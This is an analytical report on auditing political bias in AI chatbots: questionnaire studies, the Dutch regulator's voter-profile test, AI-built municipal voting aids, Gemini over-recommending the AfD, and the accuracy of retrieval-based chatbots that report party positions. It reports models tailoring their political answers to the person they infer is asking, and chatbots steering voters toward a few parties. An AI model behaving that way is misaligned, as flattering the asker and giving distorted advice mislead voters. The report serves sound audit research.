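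An auditor can separate such habits from politics by reversing the statements. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, did this with 11 older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 30 prompt variants per statement, most of which allowed a free-text answer. Their score works as follows, where "net agreement" is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree:

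bias = ½ × (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements)

A model that agrees with everything scores ½ × (1 − 1) = 0, and so does one that rejects everything. Models trained to follow instructions still leaned left on this measure, so a habit of agreeing cannot fully explain the lean. But the size of the lean varied with the prompt, and the Political Compass exaggerated it for some models.

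Newer models show the same mixture of stability and change. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, September 2026) compared multiple-choice and free-text answers on ten political topics. For seven open-weight models, the two formats gave scores on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases, with a correlation of 0.58. A questionnaire therefore only partly predicts a model's free-text answers.

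Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On multiple-choice questions, the swap reversed GPT-6 Luna's position in 20.9% of the pairs, but reversed those of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in less than 1%. Prompt sensitivity therefore varies between models, and an auditor has to measure it for each one.

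Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, each with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other features. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but asking for written reasoning before the choice changed the scores. The researchers warn against treating a score near the centre of the Political Compass as a sign of moderation. Random answers average out to the centre, so a small model may score there because it barely responds to the content of the questions.

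A model may also adjust its answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave US survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the standard test, the answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the most partisan questions. The share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt came from a self-described conservative Republican, and rose only to between 85% and 93% when it came from a progressive Democrat.

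When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the person behind the standard prompt, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) also warns that models may recognise closed questions as test items. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the left lean in a standard test is real but partly reflects what the model infers the asker expects. The models' descriptions of the asker are weak evidence of how they arrive at their answers. The change in answers after the Republican introduction is stronger evidence, and it means that a standard questionnaire cannot predict what a model will tell a conservative voter.

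### How large a gap between two parties has to be

Even if none of these problems arose, a questionnaire with 38 statements might not separate two parties. Suppose parties A and B take opposite sides on 16 of them and give the same answer to the other 22. A model sides with A on 10 of the 16 and with B on 6. The shared answers add the same number of points to both parties, so A's lead is

(10 − 6) ÷ 38 ≈ 10.5 percentage points

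This looks like a clear result. A sign test checks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each of the 16 statements were equally likely to favour either party, like 16 tosses of a fair coin:

p = 2 × (probability of 10 or more heads in 16 tosses) ≈ 0.45

Chance alone would therefore produce a split of 10 to 6 or wider, in either direction, almost half the time. For the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, the model would have to side with A at least 13 times out of 16, a lead of 26 points.

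The test treats the statements as a sample of those the editors could have chosen. Asking the same 38 a hundred times would show how consistent the model is, but the comparison would still rest on the same 16. Using more statements would strengthen the test. With 418, as in *GermanPartiesQA*, the same proportions would give a split of 110 to 66 and a p-value of about 0.001. The evidence would probably be somewhat weaker than that p-value implies, because several statements may concern the same issue and a model's answers to them are not independent.

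By this standard, the early finding that ChatGPT was closest to the Greens is weaker than it looks. On StemWijzer, Hartmann and colleagues reported 47% agreement with the Dutch green party and 40% with the Socialist Party, or 14 and 12 of the 30 statements. A sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.5 for a lead of two statements. In Germany, the Greens led the Left by 5.3 points, half the lead in the example. They led the AfD by 34 points, and replacing a few statements would be unlikely to erase that lead.

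A questionnaire can therefore support the claim that a model's answers in a given month and language, under a given matching rule, were closer to those of one group of parties than to those of another. A single party can be called the closest only if its lead holds up under a test like this one and under changes to the prompt. Neither result shows which party the model would recommend to a voter, because the prompts contained no voter's opinions.

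## The Dutch regulator's test of four chatbots with voter profiles

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), described invented voters to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French company Mistral's Le Chat) and asked which parties suited each voter. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked first the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the greens and Labour. The AP published this result eight days before the vote and warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

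The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), a privacy regulator, ran the test because it also coordinates Dutch oversight of algorithms. It had seen press reports of voters asking chatbots for advice. According to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), 11% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the whole population.

### Profiles made to fit a party

The AP used statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas to build voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. It asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile, then checked whether the advice fitted the party the profile was based on.

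A voter whose profile is built to match Party A, one of the invented parties from the first section, would support abolishing mortgage tax relief, lowering the speed limit and building a nuclear power station, and would oppose higher defence spending and higher child benefit. StemWijzer's rule gives this voter a 100% match with Party A and 0% with Party B. Such a profile is useful because any sensible matching rule would put Party A first, so a chatbot that puts Party B first has made a mistake.

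Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, give 200 for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for 15 parties. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports a total of 1,500. Both could be right if each VAA supplied 100 profiles per party and Al Jazeera counted only one VAA's profiles, but that is a guess. The difference hardly affects the main result, because even with 1,500 independent answers, the margin of error around 56% is only about 2.5 percentage points.

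How the profiles differed from each other matters more. A party has only one complete set of answers in each VAA, so 100 or 200 distinct profiles for the same party must vary in some way, such as by leaving out statements or changing a few answers. Changed answers can move a profile closer to another party. If two parties disagree on five of 30 statements, and a profile built for the first party takes the second party's side on three of those five, StemWijzer's rule ranks the second party above the first. An auditor can account for this by running every profile through the published rule and using the result as the baseline. The AP's finding doesn't depend entirely on how the profiles varied, because the AP reports that the chatbots overlooked some parties even when a profile exactly matched those parties' views.

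### What the first places imply

The chatbots put the PVV first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA first in 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). GMA Network's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* reports that 15 parties held seats in parliament. If each had the same number of profiles, a tool that matched every profile to its party would put each party first in 6.7% of cases, and these two together in 13.3%. The chatbots put one of the two first in 55% of cases, about four times as often.

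These figures also limit how often the chatbots can have been right. Even if they recognised every profile built for the two favoured parties, the remaining first places for those parties were mistakes:

share of wrong first choices ≥ 56% − 13.3% ≈ 43%

The chatbots therefore picked the right party at most 57% of the time. The true figure was probably lower, because they also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party, surprisingly often.

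One chatbot put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 80% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). By the same calculation, at least two thirds of its first choices were wrong. If all four chatbots received the same profiles, the other three must have averaged just under 50%, a large difference between products that the combined figure does not show. The AP's press release names neither the chatbot with the highest figure nor the model versions, which makes it hard to repeat the test or see whether a later version has improved.

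The chatbots almost never gave first place to the Christian democratic CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the Protestant SGP or DENK, which campaigns against discrimination. Voters for these four parties would make up 27% of the profiles, and nearly all of them got the wrong first choice. D66, the SP, the VVD and the Party for the Animals (PvdD) came first more often than these four, but much less often than the two favoured parties.

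Counting only first places is strict, since the AP had asked for three parties. If a chatbot lists the PVV first and the SGP second for an SGP profile, the voter at least sees the right party. An audit can report both how often the right party comes first and how often it appears in the top three. Random picks would score 6.7% on the first measure and 20% on the second.

### Equal numbers of profiles and real voters

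The AP's baseline works with invented profiles because the auditor decides how many belong to each party and therefore knows what share of the advice each party should get. It would not work with real users. In the polls that GMA Network cites, the PVV stood at 20% and GroenLinks-PvdA at 16%. If a random sample of voters had asked the chatbots for advice, the two parties' combined 56% of the advice would have looked less extreme against their 36% in the polls. Poll shares would not have been the right baseline either, since people do not vote on policy alone.

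The price is that the overall error rate doesn't show how many real voters would get bad advice. Suppose a chatbot recognises 90% of the profiles for the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA but only 30% of those for the other 13 parties. With equal numbers of profiles, the share of correct first choices is

(2 × 90% + 13 × 30%) ÷ 15 = 38%

If voters were spread as in the polls and all shared their party's views, it would be

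36% × 90% + 64% × 30% ≈ 52%

The same chatbot looks much better in the second calculation because the parties it recognises are the large ones. Anyone with a hit rate for each party can do both calculations. The first gives small parties the same weight as large ones, so it is the better test of equal treatment. The second estimates the harm to voters as a whole.

Profiles built around parties are also easier to match than most voters, who often fall between two or three parties. StemWijzer and Kieskompas agreed for only 43% of the people who used both in 2006, so a chatbot that disagrees with one of them about a real voter isn't necessarily wrong. A profile that reproduces a party's own positions leaves much less room for disagreement, so failing on one is stronger evidence against a chatbot. These profiles don't test how chatbots handle voters with mixed views, which a German test with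 survey respondents covers.

The two VAAs might still give different results for some of the AP's profiles, because they take party positions from different sources. An auditor could measure how often this happens by turning each party's StemWijzer answers into answers to the Kieskompas statements on the same issues and checking whether Kieskompas still ranks that party first. A chatbot that was right 57% of the time would be far less reliable than a second VAA if Kieskompas did so for 95% of the profiles, but nearly as reliable if it did so for only 60%.

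The design also leaves out some parties. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe profiles for parties in parliament, but 27 parties ran in the election. At least 12 of them had no profiles of their own, so the test could not detect whether the chatbots overlooked newcomers.

### Errors that stay on the same side

The chatbots assigned most left-wing progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative profiles to the PVV, and they almost never recommended centrist parties. The AP calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect". Many of the wrong recommendations were therefore for parties on the voter's side of politics.

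That makes these errors less serious than sending a socialist to the PVV, and an audit should distinguish the two. It could report how often the chatbot picks the correct party and how often it picks any party from the correct bloc. A chatbot that scored 40% on the first measure and 90% on the second would identify roughly what a voter wants but be of little use for choosing between parties, which is why people use a VAA. The distinction matters in the Netherlands, where a party needs less than 1% of the vote to win one of the 150 seats in parliament. A small party can lose its place in parliament to a larger party in the same bloc without any change in the balance between left and right.

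This approach works less well for the centre. If a chatbot moves CDA profiles to the PVV and D66 profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA, the errors may cancel out on a left-right scale even though the CDA and D66 both lose recommendations. The AP therefore describes the result as a more polarised and simplified version of Dutch politics, not as a lean to one side.

Most models in the questionnaire tests gave answers closer to left-wing parties, but the party these four chatbots recommended most often was on the far right. The tests used different models, so the results do not contradict each other.

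### Why the same two parties came first

The AP attributes the distortion to the fact that chatbots were not designed as voting aids and draw on training data that outsiders cannot check and on internet sources that may be wrong or outdated. Joost van der Burgt, a project manager at the AP, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that language models predict likely text, so for a voter on one side of politics they may choose a party that seems a safe choice for that side. They may also fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues.

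Fame could explain why the chatbots favoured the two parties that polls expected to win the most seats. But fame alone can't explain why JA21 came up often despite comparatively little media coverage, while the CDA, one of the country's oldest governing parties, almost never did. Perhaps the chatbots also tend to recommend parties with a clear left-wing or right-wing profile, much as some matching rules favour parties that give consistent or strong answers, although the SGP has a very distinctive conservative profile and almost never came first.

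The auditor could test these explanations by changing what the chatbot receives. One version of the prompt would include every party's answers to the statements along with the voter's. If the recommendations became accurate, the original errors probably came from missing or false knowledge of the parties. A second version would keep those answers but replace the party names with neutral labels such as "Party 1". If accuracy rose only after the names were removed, the names were influencing the advice. The AP's test measured the error and was not designed to separate these causes.

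A chatbot with web search can find the parties' current programmes, but it can also find opinion polls and news stories that mention the largest parties most often. Without search, it depends on training data that may describe an earlier election. The AP's explanation mentions both training data and the internet, so it doesn't establish which was responsible. A test that ran the same profiles with search on and off would show which it was.

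The AP reports that the same two parties came up regardless of the user's question or command, which suggests that the result did not depend on one phrasing. Prompt wording could still matter, because people rarely give a chatbot a full list of positions on VAA statements. If someone mentions only high rents and a dislike of the current government, the chatbot has much less to work with and may rely even more on whichever party seems typical.

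### Blocking the advice

The AP called on the companies to prevent their chatbots from giving voting advice. It notes that providers had earlier said they were taking measures against this, but the measures often don't work. Van der Burgt wanted chatbots to tell users they can't help with voting advice, as they do with requests about improvised weapons.

Chatbots that refused to recommend a party would avoid the errors in the AP's test, but advice is hard to separate from information. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that users should ask about parties instead of asking for a recommendation. A voter can follow that rule and still ask which parties want stricter asylum rules and lower taxes. If the chatbot names only the PVV, the voter has received much the same advice. An auditor who tests only direct requests for a recommendation would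 then record a refusal and miss the tilt.

The AP makes a similar distinction, saying that StemWijzer and Kieskompas show which parties best fit a user's preferences rather than giving voting advice. But users still get a list with one party at the top. The more important difference is that outsiders can check the VAAs' statements, party positions and calculations, whereas neither the voter nor the party can trace the mistake when a chatbot recommends the wrong party.

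### AI-built voting aids in the 2026 municipal elections

The municipal elections that followed on 18 March 2026 posed a harder problem because many parties stand in only one municipality, so a model has less text about them to learn from. The AP ran a second test and warned that chatbots ignore local parties, a warning that NL Times' *voting aid* page dates to 12 March. According to a blog post by the company Beeble, the test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral, and less than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party.

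Local parties often win a large share of the vote in these elections, so 1% is very low. The baseline depends on the municipality. If three of the ten parties on a ballot are local, equal numbers of profiles for each party would give local parties 30% of the recommendations. In a municipality without local parties, the baseline would be zero. An auditor therefore has to build the profiles from each municipality's ballot before combining the results.

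By then, some people had also built websites that looked like VAAs but used language models to produce the content. Local media reported errors in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen, and according to one headline, a voting aid recommended parties that weren't standing. *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026) contains 13 questions about these sites from Bikker, a member of parliament for the ChristenUnie, and the replies from interior minister Heerma. One of the sites, keus.nl, was based on Anthropic's Claude, and its maker had taken it offline by the time Heerma replied on 13 March, five days before the election.

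A conventional VAA can hardly make this mistake, because its makers enter the list of parties by hand. An AI-built site could also prevent it by having ordinary software compare each recommendation with the official list of candidates. Heerma wrote that the answers remain unreliable even under very strict instructions. That is a fair objection to relying on the prompt, but a check outside the model doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Even with this check, a site could still invent the positions of parties that are on the ballot, and those errors are harder for a voter to notice.

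The minister could not tell Bikker how many people had used the sites. He said the government had stayed out of voting aids because it has to remain neutral in elections, but that AI-built ones threaten the reliability, clarity and transparency of such aids. He was examining whether the state should have a role and promised to report his findings in the evaluation of the municipal elections, due before the summer. Partly because of the AP's first test, he had also begun talks with companies that offer language models. In the meantime, he advised parties that found errors to contact the sites' makers themselves. That leaves most of the checking to small local parties, which have the fewest people to do it.

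### Whether voting advice counts as high-risk

Heerma told parliament that no Dutch authority had the power to act against unreliable or opaque AI voting aids. The EU's AI Act could change that. It places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, which Heerma said include systems used to influence how people vote. The AP argues that AI systems that give voting advice should meet these requirements, for example on accuracy and consistency.

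Whether an ordinary chatbot belongs in this category is less clear, because the Act mostly classifies systems by their intended purpose. The makers of ChatGPT and Gemini offer them for general use, and the AP itself observed that nobody developed these chatbots as voting aids, which weakens the case for calling them high-risk. A company could weaken that case further by prohibiting voting advice in its terms, even if its chatbot kept giving it. But a voter receives the same recommendation whatever the company intended, and researchers whom Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien cite think that giving such advice could be enough to make a chatbot high-risk.

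A site such as keus.nl is a clearer case, since its whole purpose is to help people choose a party. Its maker could argue that it informs voters without trying to influence them, as VAA makers say of their own tools. But Frese and colleagues found that first place in a VAA can win a party extra votes, so a tool can influence voters even if its makers don't intend to persuade them. StemWijzer reaches far more voters than a small AI-built site, but it probably falls outside the Act because it uses a fixed formula that people wrote, which is not an AI system in the Act's sense.

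Heerma seems to treat the two kinds of product differently. He wrote that companies offering services based on language models fall under the Act, but that national law gives too little basis for regulating the use of other chatbots as voting aids. For those, he relied on talks with the companies and on warning voters. He added that providers of language models must themselves limit bias and systemic risks, under the supervision of the European AI Office. The AP demanded that general chatbots decline to give voting advice and that purpose-built systems meet the high-risk requirements, which fits the same division.

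Those requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, which the AP criticised, and the EU has since adopted one. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, after the Dutch provincial elections of March 2027.

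## Gemini advises 6,022 German voters

The Dutch regulator built its voter profiles around party positions, so its results may not hold for people whose views don't match any party's exactly. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) instead took the policy views of 6,022 people who had voted in the German federal election of February 2025 and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash which party each should have chosen. Gemini named the far-right AfD for 29% of them, compared with about 19% for a simple matching rule applied to the same answers.

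### Survey answers as voter profiles

In the German Longitudinal Election Study, an academic survey, people had said after the election where they stood on three trade-offs: lower taxes or more social services, easier or harder immigration, and economic growth or climate protection. They answered each on a scale from 1 to 11 and rated its importance to them from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza put these numbers into files covering 20 respondents each and uploaded them to Gemini with the wording of the questions. They told the model to add one party name per person and return the completed table without comment.

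The right party for a survey respondent isn't known, so the auditor needs a published rule to choose one. But the sample contains the mixtures of views that real voters hold, such as wanting both higher social spending and less immigration. The auditor also knows how each person voted and can check whether the advice serves some groups better than others. Because the auditor compares the chatbot with the rule on the same people, the sample doesn't need equal numbers of each party's supporters.

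### The benchmark, worked through for one respondent

The benchmark ranks parties by city-block distance with salience weights. For each of the three issues, it multiplies the distance between voter and party by the importance the voter gave the issue, then adds up the results. The party with the lowest total comes first.

Atkinson and Saproza took the positions of seven German parties from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on policy scales. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 609 experts on 279 parties in 31 countries.

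The next table applies the rule to an invented voter and three invented parties. Higher numbers mean lower taxes, less immigration and more priority for growth.

| Issue | Voter | Importance | Centre-left party | Centre-right party | Far-right party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 7 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Immigration | 11 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Climate and growth | 8 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
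| **Weighted distance** | | | **48** | **12** | **17** |

The centre-right party comes first with a total of 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 12. Its five-point lead is small, equal to a one-point difference on an issue of maximum importance.

### Ten points more for the AfD

Gemini and the benchmark recommended the same party for just under 70% of respondents. That is fairly high, given that more than half of StemWijzer users got different advice when researchers changed only the calculation method. The Christian democratic CDU/CSU, the social democratic SPD and the Greens also each received similar shares of recommendations from Gemini and the benchmark. But the left-wing party Die Linke received only 2% of Gemini's recommendations, compared with 5% under the benchmark, and Gemini hardly ever recommended the BSW, a new party that had split from Die Linke.

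Gemini's AfD share was ten points higher than the benchmark's, so at least ten in every 100 respondents must have got the AfD from Gemini and another party from the benchmark. The two disagreed for about 32 in 100 respondents, which means switches to the AfD made up roughly a third or more of all disagreements. Gemini recommended Die Linke to at most two in five of the people the benchmark had matched with it.

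Atkinson and Saproza also ran all the respondents through Gemini a second time. 85% got the same party and 15% got a different one. A single run departs from the model's usual answer no more often than two runs differ, so chance can explain at most about 15 of the 32 points. Chance can't explain the AfD's extra share, because each party's share was practically identical in both runs.

Most mismatches stayed within the left or right bloc. Gemini's additional AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the benchmark had matched with the CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and it recommended the SPD to most of those matched with Die Linke. There were two exceptions. Gemini recommended the AfD to a sizeable share of the people matched with the BSW, and the CDU/CSU to a significant number of those matched with the SPD.

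The Dutch chatbots made similar errors, but in Germany a mistake within the right bloc can matter more because the other parties, including the CDU/CSU, refuse to form a coalition with the AfD. An auditor who scored any right-wing recommendation as nearly correct would miss the significance of a voter switching from the CDU/CSU to the AfD.

Only 15% of the sample reported voting for the AfD, about half the party's share of Gemini's advice. This comparison is weaker than the one with the benchmark, because people vote for reasons other than these three issues. AfD voters may also be missing from the sample or unwilling to admit their choice. Politikpanel Deutschland's *Auswertung PPD Februar 2025* (2025), which covers the same election, puts the party at 21.0%.

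### Who got closer to a party

Gemini named a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for to just over half of the respondents. It named the party they had already chosen to just over a third, and a party further from their views to about 12%. The average gain was equivalent to about 1.5 points on an issue of maximum importance.

This is a lenient test, since a recommendation can count as an improvement and still be wrong. If the respondent in the table had voted for the centre-left party, the distance would have fallen by 31 points if Gemini had named the far-right party and by 36 if it had named the centre-right party. A chatbot that wrongly recommended the far-right party to every such voter would therefore do well on this measure.

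The gains were largest for people who had voted for the BSW or Die Linke, around ten points more than for comparable CDU/CSU voters. These people had probably chosen their party because of something the survey items left out, such as foreign policy or rents. That is more plausible than the literal reading, that they had the most to gain from Gemini's advice, which was usually to vote for another party. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that three issues capture only a fraction of what matters to voters.

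People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most, and people with the least formal education gained 32% more than those with the most. Atkinson and Saproza see this as an advantage over VAAs, whose users tend to be educated and interested in politics. But Gemini's advice was no more accurate for these groups against the benchmark, and they gained more because their votes had been further from their views. Gemini also received everyone's opinions as complete sets of numbers, so the study couldn't test whether people who know less about politics would describe their views well enough to get equally good advice.

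Accuracy for AfD voters was almost as high as the benchmark. A tool that names one party too often will usually match that party's supporters correctly, so this result is not evidence that the model had better information.

### Why the AfD came up so often

Gemini's political leanings are an unlikely cause. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, language models agreed most with left-wing parties on the Wahl-O-Mat for the same election. Chatbot ratings collected for *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) averaged 8.11 for the German Greens and 2.07 for the AfD. If models steered voters towards the parties they rate highly, the Greens should have gained.

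Language models don't always favour the AfD when they work from survey data. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024), GPT-3.5 predicted how survey respondents had voted in 2017 and overestimated support for the Greens and Die Linke. That model was older, and its prompts included respondents' social background and party loyalty, so the difference may be due to the task as much as the model.

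Atkinson and Saproza suggest several other explanations, any of which could send the respondent in the table to the far-right party:

- **Different beliefs about positions.** If Gemini placed the centre-right party at 7 on immigration instead of 9, that party's total would rise from 12 to 20, above the far-right party's 17.
- **Added issue weights.** Counting immigration double would produce the same totals, 20 and 17.
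- **A directional rule.** Multiplying the voter's and the party's distances from the midpoint of 6, then weighting by importance, gives the far-right party 142 points and the centre-right party 80.
- **Prominence.** A model that tends to name whichever party appears most often in its training data might choose the far-right party without calculating anything.

The recommendation alone therefore can't identify the cause. The movements between parties offer some clues.

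Prominence would explain why Gemini rarely named the BSW and Die Linke, but not why the CDU/CSU lost people to the AfD, since the CDU has led most of Germany's post-war governments and must appear in a great deal of text. How often a party appears in connection with a particular issue may matter more, and the AfD is the party most associated with restricting immigration.

A Hungarian test suggests that a party's newness can matter more than its size. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (Liberties, 2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026 by giving them written views that exactly matched a party's positions. Gemini identified the governing party, Fidesz, in all its replies to the Fidesz profile, but identified Tisza in only 10% of its replies to the Tisza profile. ChatGPT never put Tisza first. Tisza was the main challenger in the election but had become a major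 force only in 2024, so much of the models' training data may predate its rise. The test ran each profile only ten times, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is very large. The BSW, founded in 2024, may have had the same problem.

A directional rule can't be the whole explanation, because it should help parties that take strong positions, whether left or right. The AfD did gain, but Die Linke lost recommendations to the more moderate SPD.

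Wrong beliefs about party positions would explain the errors between neighbouring parties well. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised various issues. The models correctly picked which of four parties emphasised an issue most 58% of the time, while always giving the same answer would have scored at most 22%. They placed a single party correctly on a four-level scale only 22% of the time, below the 38% they would have scored by always giving the same answer.

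That study measured emphasis rather than party positions. But a model with the same weakness on immigration would rank the AfD as stricter than the CDU/CSU without reliably estimating the gap between them, which a distance rule depends on. The table places the CDU/CSU at 9 and the AfD at 11 on immigration, so the dividing line on that issue alone is at 10. If a model places the CDU/CSU at 7, the line moves to 9, and voters between 9 and 10 switch to the AfD.

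However, the errors would have to concern particular parties. Attia and Chudziak review other research, which found that models place extreme parties closer to the centre than human coders do. If Gemini did this to every party, the AfD and Die Linke would both look closer to moderate voters, and both should gain.

Extra weight on immigration best explains the movements across blocs. Rovny and colleagues describe the AfD as economically right-wing and the BSW as a far-left party with far-right cultural positions. People matched with the BSW probably wanted more social services and less immigration, so recommending the AfD to them makes sense only if immigration counts for more than the other issues. The same weighting could explain the movement from the SPD to the CDU/CSU. It explains Die Linke's losses only if the people matched with Die Linke wanted less immigration than the party does.

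### An experiment to separate the explanations

The prompt may also have contributed, because it did not list the parties. The benchmark always considered all seven, while Gemini could recommend the BSW only if it produced the name without being given it. An auditor could test the effect of listing the parties, along with two changes that would help explain the Dutch errors, supplying party positions and hiding party names. The same respondents would get the original prompt and three more versions, each adding one change to the one before.

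| Version | Change | Likely cause if the AfD's extra share disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original prompt) | |
| 2 | List the seven parties | Gemini had overlooked some parties |
| 3 | Add the experts' party positions | Gemini had different beliefs about the positions |
| 4 | Replace party names with labels such as "Party 1" | The names had influenced the advice |

If the AfD still received an extra share in all four versions, the cause would be how Gemini combines the answers. The auditor could then use single-issue profiles to test for a directional rule, which would match even mild opponents of immigration with the strictest party, whatever the issue's weight. To test for added weights, the auditor could swap a respondent's importance ratings for taxes and immigration and check whether Gemini's recommendations change as often as the benchmark's.

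Supplying the positions may not be enough for accurate advice. When Attia and Chudziak put the correct values in the prompt, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 95.6%, but the models only had to repeat a value they had just received. Gemini would still have to compare seven parties on three issues, or 21 weighted distances per person and 420 per file. Because it had to return only the table, it could not write out its calculations and may have relied on rough estimates. Another version of the prompt could let the model show its working or run the formula as code.

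Researchers can also test how Gemini places the parties by asking it about them directly. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier study in which a model is given two party names and picks the party further to the right. A statistical model turns the answers for 347,801 pairs into a scale that researchers can compare with the Chapel Hill placements. Applying the same procedure to immigration could show how far apart Gemini places the CDU/CSU and the AfD on that issue.

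### How far to trust the benchmark

Calling Gemini's extra AfD recommendations a tilt assumes that the benchmark is a reasonable standard. Da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues (2021) provide some support for the party positions, finding that those from euandi, a European VAA, agreed especially closely with those in the Chapel Hill expert survey. But when Gatti (2026) estimated how well parties matched their voters, in *Measuring Issue Congruence in Western Europe*, the estimates based on euandi correlated only moderately with those based on the expert survey. Atkinson and Saproza cite Gatti to justify their benchmark, but with a moderate correlation, many voters could still get different advice from a real VAA.

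Gatti also notes that expert surveys make their largest errors on new and small parties, so the benchmark is probably least reliable for the BSW. Voters also tend to place themselves near the centre of the scales, while experts readily place parties at the ends. Someone who shares the AfD's view on immigration might answer 8 and end up closer to the CDU/CSU. The benchmark may therefore recommend the AfD too rarely, which would make Gemini's tilt look larger than it is. It would also recommend Die Linke too rarely, and Gemini named that party even less often than the benchmark did.

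Other reasonable rules could give the AfD a different share. In the Swiss data, The Centre's share of the top places ranged from 13% to 22% depending on the formula, a spread about as wide as the gap between Gemini and this benchmark. An auditor should run the German respondents through several published rules. If all of them gave the AfD between 17% and 22%, Gemini's 29% would be strong evidence of tilt, but the evidence would be much weaker if the range reached 28%.

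Both sets of recommendations rely on the same three issues, so the choice of issues doesn't explain the gap between them. It does limit what we can conclude from the share of recommendations each party received, because immigration makes up a third of this questionnaire and a much smaller part of Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements. Adding more issues could shrink or widen the gap.

Processing 20 people at once may also have affected the advice, because the other rows in a file could influence the model. Shuffling the respondents into new files would test this. It is also unclear whether Gemini saw how each person had voted. Atkinson and Saproza write that it received only preferences and priorities, but they list the party each person voted for among the columns they kept before creating the files. If the files did contain the votes, Gemini could have used them, and a repeat of the study should leave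 that column out.

Few people would give a chatbot their opinions as numbers from 1 to 11, and some chatbots can also draw on earlier conversations with the user. The study also covers only one model. The Dutch test found large differences between chatbots, so others may not share Gemini's tilt toward the AfD.

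## Chatbots that report what parties stand for

Gemini may have made its extra AfD recommendations because it had some parties' positions wrong. An auditor can check for such errors by asking a chatbot where a party stands on a VAA statement and comparing the reply with the party's published answer. This test needs neither voter profiles nor a matching rule. Before the German election of February 2025, researchers at TU Dortmund University ran it on two chatbots made for voters. Wahl.Chat's replies differed from the parties' answers in 25% of cases and WAHLWEISE's in 54%.

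### How Wahl.Chat looks up a position

Five students from Munich and Cambridge launched Wahl.Chat in January 2025. By a few days before the election, more than 150,000 people had used it, according to the Technical University of Munich's article *wahl.chat*. Users type their own questions instead of responding to fixed statements.

Wahl.Chat doesn't rely on training data alone but looks for relevant text first, a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

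1. The developers split the party manifestos into short passages and store them in a database.
2. When a user asks a question, the software searches for the passages that match it best.
3. It adds those passages to the prompt, with an instruction to base the answer on them.
4. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes an answer with links to its sources.

Wahl.Chat also searches the web through the service Perplexity, for example to assess whether a promise is realistic. WAHLWEISE, which started before three state elections in 2024, combines retrieval with Meta's Llama model.

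Retrieval gives the model current manifestos without retraining, but the search may miss the relevant passage, the manifesto may not address the question, or the model may misread the retrieved text. A source link helps users catch a misreading, but not a passage the search missed.

### 380 questions for each tool

In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, the Dortmund team asked both tools where each of five parties stood on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements. One version of the question offered agree, disagree and neutral as answers, and the other asked only whether the party agreed or not. Each tool was asked 38 × 5 × 2 = 380 questions.

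| | Wahl.Chat | WAHLWEISE |
|---|---|---|
| Team finished testing | 11 February 2025 | 13 February 2025 |
| Reply differed from the party's answer | 25% | 54% |
| Lowest and highest by party | 21% (AfD), 32% (Greens) | 50%, 62% |

Guessing at random among the three answers would be wrong 67% of the time, so WAHLWEISE did only somewhat better than chance. The study also covered ChatGPT and two DeepSeek models, but they were asked for their own views, so it gives no error rate for general chatbots reporting party positions.

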